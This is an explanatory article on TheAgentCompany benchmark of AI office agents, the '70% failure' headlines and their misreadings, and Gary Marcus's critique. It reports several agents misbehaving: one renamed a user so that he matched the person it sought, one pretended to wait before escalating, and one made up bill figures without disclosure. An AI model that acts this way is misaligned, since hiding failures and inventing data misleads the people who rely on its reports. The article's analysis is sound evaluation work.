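# TheAgentCompany benchmark and the claim that AI agents fail 70% of the time

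## How TheAgentCompany tests AI agents and what it found

TheAgentCompany is a benchmark that tests AI agents on a fixed set of 175 office and programming tasks in a simulated software company, using a fixed grading method. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a web browser and a terminal, which it uses to carry out a task over many steps on its own. For example, an agent checking an expense report might open the files, add up the amounts, and message a colleague about a missing receipt. It continues until it judges the task done or reaches a limit.

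Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and a group of independent co-authors published the benchmark in December 2024 and revised the results in May 2025. The best agent fully completed 24% of the tasks in the first version and 30% in the second. The 70% of tasks it did not fully complete in the second version became the failure rate that later made headlines.

Rapid progress in language models had led to talk of agents automating people's jobs. Graham Neubig, the Carnegie Mellon professor who directed the project, wanted to see how well agents worked in a real office. Neubig explains in *Worst Employees You’ll Never Hire*, Warehouse Automation's reprint of a Carnegie Mellon news story, that other researchers could not have repeated an experiment run inside an actual company, so the team made up a company in which anybody could run the same tests repeatedly.

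Existing tests covered only a small part of office work. SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, gives a model a reported problem in a real program and checks whether its fix works. In an interview for PYMNTS's *Are AI Agents Ready to Take Over Human Work?*, co-author Boxuan Li called that kind of test simplified, because a software engineer also has to navigate a computer and a browser before writing any code. TheAgentCompany grades the main job and the small chores around it together.

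### The simulated firm

In *TheAgentCompany*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2025) built a self-contained environment, with its own internal websites and data, to imitate a small software company. The fictional firm sells databases, a search engine and AI services. Its products are real open-source projects presented as its own, including JanusGraph as the graph database and RisingWave as the streaming database. The firm also has quarterly goals, an employee handbook, a payroll document and a sales director.

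Work at the firm happens in four web services, all of them open-source counterparts of products that ordinary companies use:

- GitLab stores the code and the technical wiki.
- Plane tracks projects: who has which piece of work, and whether it is finished.
- ownCloud holds shared files and lets users edit documents and spreadsheets in the browser.
- RocketChat is the company chat.

The agent also gets a local workspace, the equivalent of an employee's laptop, where it can run terminal commands, write and execute programs, and open a browser. Everything runs on the tester's own machines with the data already loaded, and a script sets up the starting state for each task.

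Unlike most earlier benchmarks, TheAgentCompany includes simulated colleagues, played by a language model, whom the agent can message in the company chat. The roster lists 17 of them, each with a name, an age, a job and a set of chat channels, and most with a short description of their duties. For example, Sarah Johnson is the chief technology officer and Priya Sharma writes documentation. Some tasks are impossible without talking to them. In one, the agent has to arrange a meeting between Emily Zhou, who is free on Wednesday and Thursday, and Liu Qiang, who is free only on Thursday. In the paper's example, an agent asked both, chose Thursday at 10:30 and got both to confirm. In another task, the equipment that a department wanted cost more than its budget, and the agent negotiated the order down.

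Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet simulates every colleague in every run, so strong and weak agents deal with equally competent co-workers. The researchers picked it after it imitated a human colleague most convincingly in preliminary trials.

Other researchers reused the four services and the simulated employees in *TheMCPCompany* (2025), a later benchmark for agents with very large sets of tools. The paper describes the setting as closer to real applications than other agent benchmarks, but a more important reason for the choice was that the four services are large and allow many different actions.

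### Choosing and building the tasks

The team started from O\*NET, a US Department of Labor database of occupations and their tasks. They roughly estimated each occupation's economic value by multiplying its number of workers by its median salary. General managers, registered nurses, software developers and financial managers all ranked high. The team excluded nursing because so much of it is physical. They chose a software company as the setting because it could include most of the other occupations and they had firsthand experience of that kind of workplace.

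The tasks came from the O\*NET lists, the co-authors' own experience of each kind of job, and brainstorming with language models. The authors favoured concrete tasks with a clear end because a program would have to mark them. Twenty computer science students, software engineers and project managers spent over two months and about 3,000 person-hours creating the tasks, and some of the more complex ones took more than ten hours each to design and test. Every task needed screenshots proving that a correct solution earned full marks. The lead authors reviewed the code, and someone who had not written the task did a final check of how its points were divided.

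The finished set has 175 tasks: 69 in software engineering, 29 in human resources, 28 in project management, 15 in administration, 14 in data science, 12 in finance and 8 that fit none of these categories. Software, human resources and project management make up 126 of the tasks, so results in those areas largely determine any overall percentage. Failing every finance task would lower an agent's overall score by only about seven percentage points.

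The team deliberately varied the difficulty of the tasks. In the university's story, which Warehouse Automation reprinted, Neubig described some as easy, some as hard, and some as hard with easy parts. The team confirmed that each task was achievable, but he said they had tried to set them so that no one could do them all, which made low scores in the first round part of the design.

### How the scoring works

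Each task comes with a written instruction, a list of checkpoints and a program that marks them. A checkpoint is an intermediate milestone of the task, worth a set number of points, with more points for more important milestones. Two scores come out of this:

> Full completion score = 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint, otherwise 0
>
> Partial completion score = ½ × (points earned ÷ points available) + ½ × (full completion score)

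The 24% and 30% figures are full completion rates, which are averages of the first score over all 175 tasks. The second score gives partial credit for unfinished tasks, but always less than 50%. On an eight-point task, an agent that earns seven points scores about 44%, while one that earns all eight scores 100%.

TheAgentCompany illustrates this with a task about RisingWave, the firm's streaming database. The project team works in sprints, fixed periods with an agreed list of work, and the agent has to close one sprint and prepare the next. It must move the unfinished items to the new sprint in Plane and notify the people responsible for them in RocketChat. It must also fetch the RisingWave code from GitLab and run a script that measures how much of the code the automated tests cover. Finally, it has to put a summary of the result in ownCloud and revise it based on feedback from a simulated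 project manager.

The checkpoints are worth eight points in total. An agent that earns four gets a partial completion score of ½ × 4/8 + ½ × 0, or 25%. This result counts as a failure in the full completion rate, just as it would if the agent had never managed to open Plane.

Ordinary code does most of the marking. A short program can check whether an item in Plane has moved, a file exists in ownCloud, or the agent messaged the right person. Code is of little use for judging whether a written report covers the right points, so TheAgentCompany uses a language model to mark deliverables like that, in 51 of the 175 tasks. This marker is Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was also the best-performing agent in December 2024. It may favour work that resembles its own, although a Google model came first in the next round under the same marker.

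### The results in December 2024 and May 2025

To operate a computer, a language model needs an agent framework, which is software that gives it tools and carries out its actions. TheAgentCompany used OpenHands, an open-source framework, for nearly all its runs. OpenHands shows the model the task, and the model replies with an action (a terminal command, a few lines of Python or a click in the browser). OpenHands then executes the action and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action.

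The December 2024 version covered ten models. The May 2025 revision added two newer ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, along with a trial of a second framework. A selection of the results on OpenHands:

| Model | Added in | Full completion rate | Partial completion score | Steps per task | Cost per task (US$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | May 2025 | 30.3% | 39.3% | 27.2 | 4.20 |
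| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 26.3% | 36.4% | 27.8 | 4.10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | December 2024 | 24.0% | 34.4% | 29.2 | 6.30 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash (Google) | December 2024 | 11.4% | 19.0% | 39.9 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | December 2024 | 8.6% | 16.7% | 14.6 | 1.30 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | December 2024 | 7.4% | 14.1% | 23.0 | 3.20 |
| Nova Pro (Amazon) | December 2024 | 1.7% | 5.7% | 19.6 | 1.60 |
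| Qwen2 72B (Alibaba) | December 2024 | 1.1% | 4.2% | 23.7 | 0.30 |

Of the 175 tasks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet fully completed 42 (24%), Gemini 2.5 Pro 53, and Qwen2 two. The spread between agents within a single round was much larger than the gain between rounds, so in December 2024 a claim about what "AI agents" could do depended heavily on which agent the speaker meant. Neubig, who had earlier helped build a test of agents on websites, said that 24% was about what he had expected or slightly better.

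The six-point rise from December to May is not purely a difference between models, because the two new models ran on a later release of OpenHands. The older release did not support them, and the team did not rerun the earlier models on the later one. Results from a second framework, OWL RolePlay, which splits the work among several cooperating agents, show how much a framework can matter. GPT-4o completed 8.6% of the tasks on OpenHands but 4.0% on OWL RolePlay, where it ran alongside the smaller model o3-mini. The main agent in OWL RolePlay hands browsing to a specialised agent, which often ran out of steps before it finished. The main agent then tried again with a new plan, but the browsing agent frequently failed to pick up where it had left off.

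Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30.3% of the tasks, and partial credit raised its score by only nine points, to 39.3%. Based on the scoring formula, it earned an average of roughly a quarter of the available points on the tasks it failed, though some of those failures were near misses.

More steps did not mean better work. Gemini 2.0 Flash took the most, about 40 per task, but got stuck in loops or wandered aimlessly through the environment. GPT-4o used fewer than 15, which saved money, and TheAgentCompany suggests that it was better at giving up early on tasks beyond its ability. Llama 3.1 cost more than twice as much per task as GPT-4o and completed slightly fewer tasks.

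### Which kinds of work went well

Xu and colleagues conclude that agents could do a good portion of the simpler tasks alone but could not yet do the long, difficult ones. The results by department don't follow that divide between simple and difficult tasks. The numbers below are for fully completed tasks.

| Kind of work | Tasks | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
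| Software engineering | 69 | 26 (38%) | 21 (30%) | 9 (13%) |
| Project management | 28 | 11 (39%) | 10 (36%) | 5 (18%) |
| Human resources | 29 | 10 (34%) | 7 (24%) | 0 |
| Data science | 14 | 2 (14%) | 2 (14%) | 0 |
| Administration | 15 | 2 (13%) | 0 | 1 (7%) |
| Finance | 12 | 1 (8%) | 1 (8%) | 0 |
| Other | 8 | 1 (13%) | 1 (13%) | 0 |

Agents did far better at software work than at administrative and financial tasks, though most people would rank the software work as harder. The administrative and financial tasks include filling in a spreadsheet, collecting details from several colleagues and reading a scanned document. Few of them need much training, unlike software engineering. The authors suspect that the gap comes from how companies develop language models. Public code is plentiful and prominent benchmarks reward coding, whereas a finance department's paperwork stays inside the company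 and rarely ends up in training data. They did not test this hypothesis.

The contrast between coding and office work can be exaggerated, though. All three models in the table did as well at project management as at programming, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did nearly as well at human resources. The lowest-scoring categories also contain few tasks, so one more success in finance would have doubled Gemini's result there.

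Grouping the same tasks by the service they require shows that ownCloud, the file and document service, is a particular obstacle. Gemini 2.5 Pro completed nine of the 70 tasks that need ownCloud (12.9%) and 44 of the other 105 (42%). The paper attributes this to the complicated interface of browser-based office software. The interface may not be the whole explanation, since ownCloud tasks also tend to involve documents and spreadsheets, but no other service lowered the results as much. The paper also names RocketChat as a weak spot. GPT-4o completed 5% of the tasks that need the chat, against 8.6% overall, but the gap was much smaller for Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 29% against 30%.

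### How the agents failed

TheAgentCompany also gives examples, taken from records of the agents' actions, of mistakes that a human would be unlikely to make. It includes no count of how often each kind occurred.

The best-known failure involved a welcome pop-up that covered the page when the agent opened ownCloud. On many tasks, the agent never managed to click the "x" to close it. Neubig called it "a silly little thing that wouldn't bother a human at all". OpenHands converts each web page into text before the model reads it, and according to co-author Yufan Song's account in PYMNTS, the text did not include the close button. OWL RolePlay, which works from images of the page, had less trouble with the pop-up but clicked on the wrong things more often elsewhere. At least part of the failure therefore came from the framework, and displaying the page differently would fix that part without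 changing the model.

Other failures are harder to blame on the tools. One task required the agent to introduce itself around the company. It asked a simulated colleague, Alex, whom it should meet next, and Alex told it to talk to Chen Xinyi and described her as a great person to connect with. The agent never followed up with her and treated the task as complete. It had asked the right question and understood nothing of what the answer was for. (The simulated colleague slipped as well: Alex placed Chen Xinyi on the frontend team, while the company roster has her as the human resources manager.)

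In a smaller case, the agent had to write its answers to a file whose name ended in "docx", the extension for Microsoft Word documents. It wrote plain text into the file, and the task failed. The instructions did not mention Word, but an office worker would have known from the file name to use that format.

TheAgentCompany groups the strangest mistakes under the heading "deceiving oneself". One agent could not find the person it needed to question in RocketChat, so it gave another user that person's name. Li described a similar case to PYMNTS, in which an agent had to message a colleague, wait ten minutes and contact the chief executive if no reply came. The records showed that it had "simulated" the ten minutes and escalated at once. Li said the agent was able to wait but "just decided not to".

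## The 70% headlines and Gary Marcus's case against the year of agents

In the spring of 2025, reporters wrote that the best agent tested on TheAgentCompany had completed 24% of its tasks the previous December, mostly treating the result as a comic story about an office full of bots. From late June, news coverage focused on a 70% failure rate. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, cited the 70% figure that summer as part of his case that AI agents were falling far short of what their makers had promised for 2025.

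### From 24% completed to 70% wrong

Carnegie Mellon's own news story did not include the 70% figure. Warehouse Automation's reprint includes the line "Simulated Company Shows Most AI Agents Flunk the Job" and gives the December results, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 24% and every other agent was far behind. The writer jokes about "incompetent employees" and uses the scores to reassure people worried about their jobs, but the scores match the paper's.

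The first headlines kept the joking tone. Newser published *Fake Firm Staffed With Bots Was a 'Total Disaster'* (2025) on 4 May. Joe Wilkins called the results "laughably chaotic" in *Professors Staffed a Fake Company Entirely With AI Agents*, an article for the technology site Futurism. Both headlines describe a firm run by bots, but in the experiment each agent worked alone on one task at a time, among simulated colleagues. Wilkins also named Amazon's Nova Pro as the worst performer, though Alibaba's Qwen2 had completed fewer tasks.

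The 70% wording dates from a June 2025 headline, "AI agents wrong ~70% of time: Carnegie Mellon study". Norman shared it on the discussion site Lemmy, where the post drew 283 comments. The number matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of the paper's twelve models, but the headline treats uncompleted tasks as wrong ones and applies that model's result to AI agents in general. This generalization makes agents look better than they did in the paper, because most of the other models failed more than 90% of the tasks.

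Futurism covered the benchmark again in July. In *The Percentage of Tasks AI Agents Are Currently Failing At*, Wilkins reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had failed to complete office tasks 70% of the time and that partial credit lowered this only to 61.7%. The correct figure is 60.7%, since the paper gives a partial completion score of 39.3%, and the one-point error is probably a subtraction mistake. Under the benchmark's scoring formula, a score of 39.3% means Gemini earned about 48% of the available points on an average task, so neither 61.7% nor 60.7% directly measures how much work it left undone.

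Wilkins wrote that researchers had released the paper in May, but they had published it in December 2024 and revised it in May. He had already covered the first results and didn't connect them to the new ones in his July article, so a reader of both articles could easily think that two separate studies had reached the same gloomy conclusion. The July article also lists failure rates for GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Nova Pro, all from the December round, but omits Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the other new model in the revision, which finished only four points behind Gemini.

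### Errors in later versions

Other retellings changed the study more. AI Agent Store's newsletter *Coding Weekly AI News* (2025), covering the last week of June, described the study as released that week. It reported that agents failed about 70% of the time and completed only 34% of the tasks, which adds up to 104%. The 34% is probably Claude 3.5 Sonnet's partial completion score from December, which doesn't measure the share of tasks completed and is for a different model than the 70%.

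Some writers mistook TheAgentCompany for a test of how often chatbots answer questions correctly. In a forum post titled *Carnegie Mellon research shows AI agents fail accuracy tests*, one writer took the result to mean that everyday chatbots are "incorrect seven times out of ten". People replied with their own stories of bad answers, including one about a chatbot that said a closed restaurant was open. An agent in the benchmark could give accurate answers throughout and still fail because it didn't save a file in the right folder.

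Swaney (2025), in *Researchers Give Artificial Intelligence Failing Grade in use by Employees*, credited Salesforce as Carnegie Mellon's partner in the research. The benchmark paper lists authors from Carnegie Mellon and Duke University as well as independent authors, and its acknowledgements list Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, as the funder. Neither the author list nor the acknowledgements mention Salesforce, which sells AI agents. The mistake matters because a bad result is more convincing when a company that sells the product helped produce it.

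Wrong dates are the most misleading of these errors, because they attach an old result to new models. On 26 January 2026, TechCentral.ie (2026) reported the experiment as evidence of what "current AI" struggled to do, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the best performer. That result was 13 months old, and the researchers' revision had already replaced it at the top of the table. Audience Intelligence's *The Number Everyone Already Knew* dated the study to May 2026 and described it as a test of software engineering alone, although 106 of the 175 tasks involve other kinds of work. On a companion page, Audience Intelligence wrongly said that human engineers had judged the solutions, when programs graded them with help from a language model on some tasks.

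### The promises Marcus was answering

Marcus criticized predictions that company leaders had made at the start of 2025. In his blog post *Reflections*, OpenAI chief executive Altman (2025) wrote that "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" that year and change what companies produce. He hedged with "may" and "first", but the press immediately dropped the "may". NDTV's *AI Agents In Workforce This Year?* (2025) opened with a prediction that agents "will" join the workforce. Later coverage similarly dropped qualifications from the evidence against agents.

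Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further in an interview with the Financial Times that January, which Marcus quotes. Amodei thought 2025 would be the year in which AI could do what a PhD student or a professional early in their career can do. Marc Benioff of Salesforce spoke of a "digital labor revolution" worth trillions of dollars, as the computer scientist Cal Newport recalls in *Why Didn’t AI “Join the Workforce” in 2025?*

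Marcus had published his own forecast, *25 AI Predictions for 2025, from Marcus on AI* (Marcus, 2025), on 1 January, a few days before Altman's post. He wrote that agents would be "endlessly hyped" during the year but "far from reliable", except possibly in very narrow uses. He listed this under "high confidence", along with forecasts that hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and reasoning errors would persist.

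The forecast about agents is hard to score because Marcus set no threshold for "reliable" and did not say which uses counted as narrow. A coding agent that worked well could be either a counterexample or one of the exceptions. On the same list, Marcus predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks in his bet with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage, which is much easier to check. He later counted the agents forecast as correct, and Fortune (2025) also concluded in December that vendors had been too optimistic about the year.

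In another post that January, Marcus (2025) wrote that the hype about agents was right in the long term. He expected everyone to have agents eventually and companies to have armies of them, doing a huge fraction of human knowledge work and worth trillions of dollars. He disagreed with AI companies about when this would happen and what technology it would take. He thought it would probably not happen this decade outside narrow uses, and for 2025 he expected only demonstrations that worked some of the time. His example was a scheduling feature OpenAI had just released. Scheduling is simple compared with running a business, but a scheduler that sometimes misses tasks is of little use.

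### How Marcus used the benchmark

With five months of 2025 left, Marcus returned to the subject in *AI Agents have, so far, mostly been a dud* (Marcus, 2025). He granted that the big companies had all introduced agents, as promised, but complained that none of the agents, to his knowledge, was reliable outside narrow uses.

Marcus mentions TheAgentCompany in one sentence of the post, where he cites Futurism's July article and describes the Carnegie Mellon benchmark as showing "failure rates of 70% on some tasks". He does not discuss the paper or name the model. His wording is also inaccurate, because 70% is the share of the whole task set that the best agent, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did not complete. "Some tasks" understates the evidence for his own side by implying that agents did better on the rest. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to complete 61% of the tasks even in project management, its best category,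 and 92% in finance.

He had plenty of other evidence, of uneven quality:

- OpenAI warned, when it launched ChatGPT agent, that the product could still make mistakes and brought new risks because it worked directly with users' data.
- Business customers were disappointed. The research firm CB Insights surveyed more than 40 of them in March and found problems with reliability, integration and security, as Fortune (2025) reported.
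- Armando Solar-Lezama, a professor at MIT, compared AI coding tools to a new credit card for running up "technical debt", the future cost of fixing hastily written code.
- A company called Penrose tested whether models could keep track of account balances over a year of real transactions, and Marcus took from the result that errors compound over time. ChatGPT agent was not yet out when the test ran, as he acknowledged.
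- In a large security exercise, attackers got past even the most secure agent 1.45% of the time. That came to more than 1,500 successful attacks.

Marcus also cited an anonymous complaint on Reddit and an AI enthusiast who could find no use for ChatGPT agent. These anecdotes show that some people were disappointed, but not how many. The security result and the Penrose test are stronger evidence, and neither depends on TheAgentCompany, so correcting the 70% figure does little to weaken Marcus's case. Even if the figure were right, it would not establish his explanation for the failures, because a low score could have many causes.

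### Mimicry and errors that add up

Marcus's explanation starts with what he calls mimicry. A language model learns to produce the kinds of words people use when they carry out a task, and the words often fit the situation, but in his view the model does not understand what it is doing. It has "no concept of what it means to delete a database", so whether it avoids deleting one depends on which pattern it happens to reproduce. In 2019, he and the computer scientist Ernest Davis had called what was missing "deep understanding".

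Several of the failures in TheAgentCompany fit this description. For example, one agent asked whom to meet next and then ignored the answer. The pop-up that blocked the file service fits less well, because even an agent with deep understanding couldn't click a button missing from its view of the page.

Marcus then points out that agents work in many steps. Each step is another chance to go wrong, and sooner or later the errors catch up. He gives no formula, but a simple one shows how strong the effect could be. Suppose that every step has the same chance *p* of going right, that the steps succeed or fail independently, and that a single error ruins the task for good. Then, for a task of *n* steps:

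> Chance of completing the task = *p*ⁿ

Gemini 2.5 Pro took an average of 27.2 steps per task and completed 30.3% of tasks. Solving for *p* gives about 95.7%, or one error in every 23 steps. An agent could therefore get nearly every step right and still fail most of its tasks. The table shows how quickly the completion rate changes with per-step reliability and the number of steps.

| Reliability per step | Tasks completed at 27 steps | Tasks completed at 54 steps |
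|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| 95.7% | 30.5% | 9.3% |
| 99% | 76.2% | 58.1% |
| 99.9% | 97.3% | 94.7% |

The same arithmetic can support optimism. Cutting the error rate from 4.3% to 1% per step would raise completion of 27-step tasks from about 30% to 76%, so modest improvements in a model could greatly raise its score. But Marcus's standard is much higher, because he wants agents that people can trust with a calendar or a bank account. To complete 99% of 27-step tasks, an agent could make only one error in about 2,700 steps.

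Versions of this calculation appear in business writing and are easy to confuse with measurements. *A Pragmatic View Of AI Agents In The Enterprise*, by the consulting firm Oliver Wyman, states that a model with 80% reliability per step fails 70% of the time after five steps. The exact figure is 67%, and it is calculated from the assumed 80%, not measured by testing an agent. Audience Intelligence treated the 30% success rate from TheAgentCompany as the rate for a single step and calculated that a five-step workflow would succeed 0.24% of the time. This counts the compounding twice, because the 30% is already the success rate for whole tasks of about 27 steps.

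### What the arithmetic leaves out

Real agents can fix some of their mistakes. If a command fails, for example, the agent sees the error message and can try something else. A step in TheAgentCompany is one call to the language model, and many steps only open a page or list some files. An agent that fixed half its errors could make an error in 8.6% of its steps and still complete about 30% of its tasks, ignoring the extra steps the repairs take.

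The errors are not independent either. The same pop-up got in the way on many tasks, and Gemini did far worse on tasks that needed the file service than on the rest. In an extreme case, 70% of the tasks could each contain one obstacle that the agent can never get past, while it performs every other step perfectly. The completion rate would again be 30%, but without errors accumulating gradually, and more attempts would not help. Newport describes a similar failure outside the benchmark, in which ChatGPT agent spent 14 minutes trying to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website.

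Dependence between steps can also make results worse than the formula suggests. In bookkeeping, a wrong balance carries over into the next month's calculation, so one early error can spoil many later steps that are otherwise correct.

The number of steps is a poor measure of a task's length because it depends on how the agent behaves. GPT-4o tended to give up early and took about 15 steps, while Gemini 2.0 Flash often went round in loops and took about 40, yet they completed similar shares of the tasks. The formula gives GPT-4o a reliability of about 85% per step and Gemini 2.0 Flash about 95%, mostly because they stopped at different points. The 95.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro therefore illustrates how errors could add up and is not a measurement.

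Errors also compound when people do long jobs, but people get through them by noticing that something looks wrong and going back. Marcus's case therefore depends mostly on his argument about mimicry. If agents do not understand what they are doing, they will often miss their own errors, and the assumption that errors are permanent becomes more accurate. The agent that renamed another user to match the person it was looking for had noticed a problem, but it hid the problem instead of fixing it.

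Marcus doubts that language models will ever be a sound basis for agents. He wants neurosymbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit symbols and rules, built around "world models" that represent how things are and how they change. He guessed that this approach received about 1% of AI investment, probably less. Xu and colleagues were more hopeful, concluding from the same benchmark that newer language models were making significant progress and becoming cheaper to run. On their view, scores on these tasks should keep rising as the models improve. Marcus's view allows for higher scores, but implies that agents will keep making serious, unpredictable blunders as long as they rely on language models alone.

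## What the 70% figure measures and what it leaves out

Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to complete 70% of the tasks in TheAgentCompany. Defenders of AI agents can accept that result and still dispute reading it as an error rate for agents in general. Most objections to that reading are sound, but several support the sceptics' case as much as the defenders'.

### Unfinished work and wrong work

The two published scores are enough to work out how much Gemini got done on the tasks it did not complete. The formula for the partial completion score, rearranged and averaged over all tasks, gives:

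> Share of points earned = 2 × 39.3% − 30.3% = 48.3%

Gemini earned every point on the 30.3% of tasks it completed. The remaining 18 percentage points came from the 69.7% it failed:

> Share of points earned on failed tasks = (48.3% − 30.3%) ÷ 69.7% = 25.8%

This calculation weights all tasks equally. *Towards Self-Evolving Agents* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) instead adds up the points across the whole benchmark and lists 361 out of 776 for Gemini, or 46.5%.

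The same method gives very different results by department. Gemini earned 44% of the points on the project management tasks it failed, but only 13% on the administrative tasks it failed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed none of the 12 finance tasks, yet earned 38% of the points.

Some of the failures may also be grading errors. Yang and colleagues found that some tasks had ambiguous or slightly inaccurate instructions, and that some grading programs were too rigid to accept every valid solution. They give only case studies, so the number of affected tasks is unknown. As a safeguard, Xu and colleagues give an agent full credit if its final result is correct, even if the grader misjudged an earlier step.

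A sceptic can reply that points measure useful work poorly. In one finance task, the agent has to fill in part of a US tax form and ask the finance director about two ambiguous questions. Contacting the director is worth three of the eight points. An agent that messages him but leaves the form blank earns 38% of the points without producing anything the company can file.

The full completion rate does not distinguish an agent that hides its failure from one that admits it, though hiding it is worse. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025) studied agents attempting 16 tasks, 14 of them from TheAgentCompany. One agent could not read the numbers in a set of scanned bills, so it made up plausible ones and put them in a spreadsheet without saying so. This could lead an employer to pay the wrong amount, whereas admitting that it could not read the bills would not.

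Whether half-finished work is worth anything therefore depends on how easily a person can see where it went wrong. In one of Wang and colleagues' trials, the agent Manus got stuck looking for data files. After a human worker found the files, Manus did the analysis correctly, and 68.7% faster than the worker alone. But workers who handed a whole task to an AI tool took 17.7% longer than those who used no AI, partly because they had to check and debug the results. (They may also have been less skilled to begin with.)

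### One agent and 175 tasks

The 70% figure is the failure rate of the best of twelve models, most of which did far worse. A sceptic can fairly say that the headline understates how often a typical agent fails, and a defender can answer that a company would buy the best one.

Even for Gemini, 175 tasks give only a rough estimate. If they were a random sample from a large pool of similar tasks, the usual 95% margin of error would be:

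> 1.96 × √(0.303 × 0.697 ÷ 175) ≈ 0.068, or about 7 percentage points either way

That puts Gemini's completion rate on such a pool between about 23% and 37%. It completed seven more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a difference too small to establish which model was better.

The margin of error does not apply to office work in general, because the team chose and wrote the tasks by hand instead of sampling them at random. Adding a thousand more tasks of the same kind would shrink the margin but would not make the benchmark more representative.

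The completion rate also depends on the mix of tasks. Nearly 40% of them are in software engineering, one of Gemini's best categories. If the six named departments counted equally, Gemini's completion rate would be 25% instead of 30%. On the administrative and finance tasks alone, it completed three out of 27, or 11%.

Results can also vary widely within one field. *Benchmarking LLM Agents for Wealth-Management Workflows* (2025) tested GPT-4o in OpenHands on the 12 original finance tasks and 12 new ones. The agent earned 15% of the points on the original tasks and 49% on the new ones. Both sets are small, but a finance department could draw opposite conclusions from them.

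Xu and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits, including that the tasks are "generally on the more straightforward side" because programs had to grade the work. The tasks have clear goals and exclude creative work such as inventing a new product or designing a system's architecture. Real assignments are often vaguer, so an agent that fails 70% of these tasks might well fail more of an employee's actual work.

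The paper also warns against using the benchmark to judge whether AI could fully automate a particular job, since the benchmark does not cover all the tasks in any occupation. A 70% failure rate therefore does not mean that agents could take over the other 30% of a job, or that they are useless to the person doing it.

### No human baseline

Xu and colleagues recorded no human scores on the benchmark because a single task can take anywhere from ten minutes to several hours, and they could not afford to recruit enough people with the right backgrounds. A failure rate of 70% sounds terrible partly because readers assume that a competent employee would fail almost none of the tasks, which the benchmark did not measure. People did complete every task while testing the benchmark, which shows that the tasks are possible but not how often a new employee would pass every checkpoint on a first attempt.

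People would probably score below 100% on the benchmark. Some administrative and human resources tasks contain deliberate traps that could catch people as well as agents. On *OS-Marathon* (2026), a separate test of long, repetitive computer work, people completed 82.6% of the tasks.

Wang and colleagues later compared people with agents on 16 tasks. They hired three qualified freelancers for each task, 48 in all, and let them use any software, including AI. They gave the same tasks to four agents: ChatGPT agent, Manus, and OpenHands with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. Checkpoint programs graded everyone's work, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the humans'. Sixteen tasks are too few to provide the missing human baseline for all 175 of the benchmark's tasks, but the results make it unlikely that people would do as badly as the agents did.

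The agents were much faster and cheaper than the freelancers. On tasks that both humans and agents completed, the agents took 88.3% less time. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude Sonnet 4. An employer could run the Claude agent ten times for the price of one freelancer's task. That only helps if someone can cheaply tell which attempt succeeded, which is harder when agents invent data.

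### The model or its tools

Gemini's result also depends on the software around the model. In *TheMCPCompany*, released in October 2025, researchers from Brown University and Microsoft adapted the same 175 tasks to measure how much an agent's tools affect its results. They tested six models in OpenHands under three conditions. In the first, the agent used a text-based browser, as in the original benchmark.

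In the second, dedicated tools replaced the browser. An agent could send a chat message with a single command instead of opening RocketChat and typing it there. It had to search for each tool in a catalogue of more than 13,000, most of them irrelevant to these tasks. In the third, the researchers gave the agent a short list of tools sufficient for each task, 6.5 on average. The table shows full completion rates.

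| Model | Browser | Searching for tools | Given the right tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 31.4% | 39.4% | 48.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 34.9% | 39.4% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5 | 40.0% | 42.3% | 44.6% |
| o3 | 22.9% | 37.1% | 40.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 24.6% | 22.9% | 38.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 23.0% | 27.4% | 36.0% |

With the right tools, o3's failure rate fell from 77% to 59% without any change to the model. GPT-5 gained much less, and GPT-5-mini did slightly worse when it had to search for tools. The average completion rate across the six models was 29% with the browser, 35% with tool search and 43% with the right tools.

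Part of the reason is probably ownCloud, the file service whose welcome pop-up had blocked so many agents. The dedicated tools let an agent download a spreadsheet, edit it with Python and upload it again without opening the web page. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had done as well on the ownCloud tasks in the original benchmark as on the rest, the headline failure rate would have been 58%. Some of the ownCloud tasks would probably have been hard even with better tools, though.

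These results are not directly comparable with the original 30.3%. The researchers reworded task instructions that contained web addresses, and they changed or removed checkpoints that relied on the agent's browsing history. They also used a newer version of OpenHands and added hints, such as telling agents never to finish a task without checking whether a colleague had replied. Comparing the columns with each other is fairer, but only the agents that searched for tools got advice to try three or four approaches before giving up, which may account for some of their gains.

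Even when people picked out its tools by hand, the best model failed 52% of the tasks, as the last column shows. The researchers examined 24 tasks that GPT-4.1 completed when given the right tools but failed when it had to search for them. In half of these, it found the right tools but did not follow the instructions. For example, when told to delete all the code repositories, it deleted only some. It failed to find the tools in only three tasks.

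The framework affects scores on other benchmarks as well. In *UniACE*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran models from several benchmarks in one common framework. On a test of retail customer service, GPT-4o's score fell from 61.2% to 28.7%, while the older GPT-3.5 Turbo's rose from 20.0% to 55.7%. A benchmark score measures a model together with its framework, so a low score alone doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

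### An agent that takes notes

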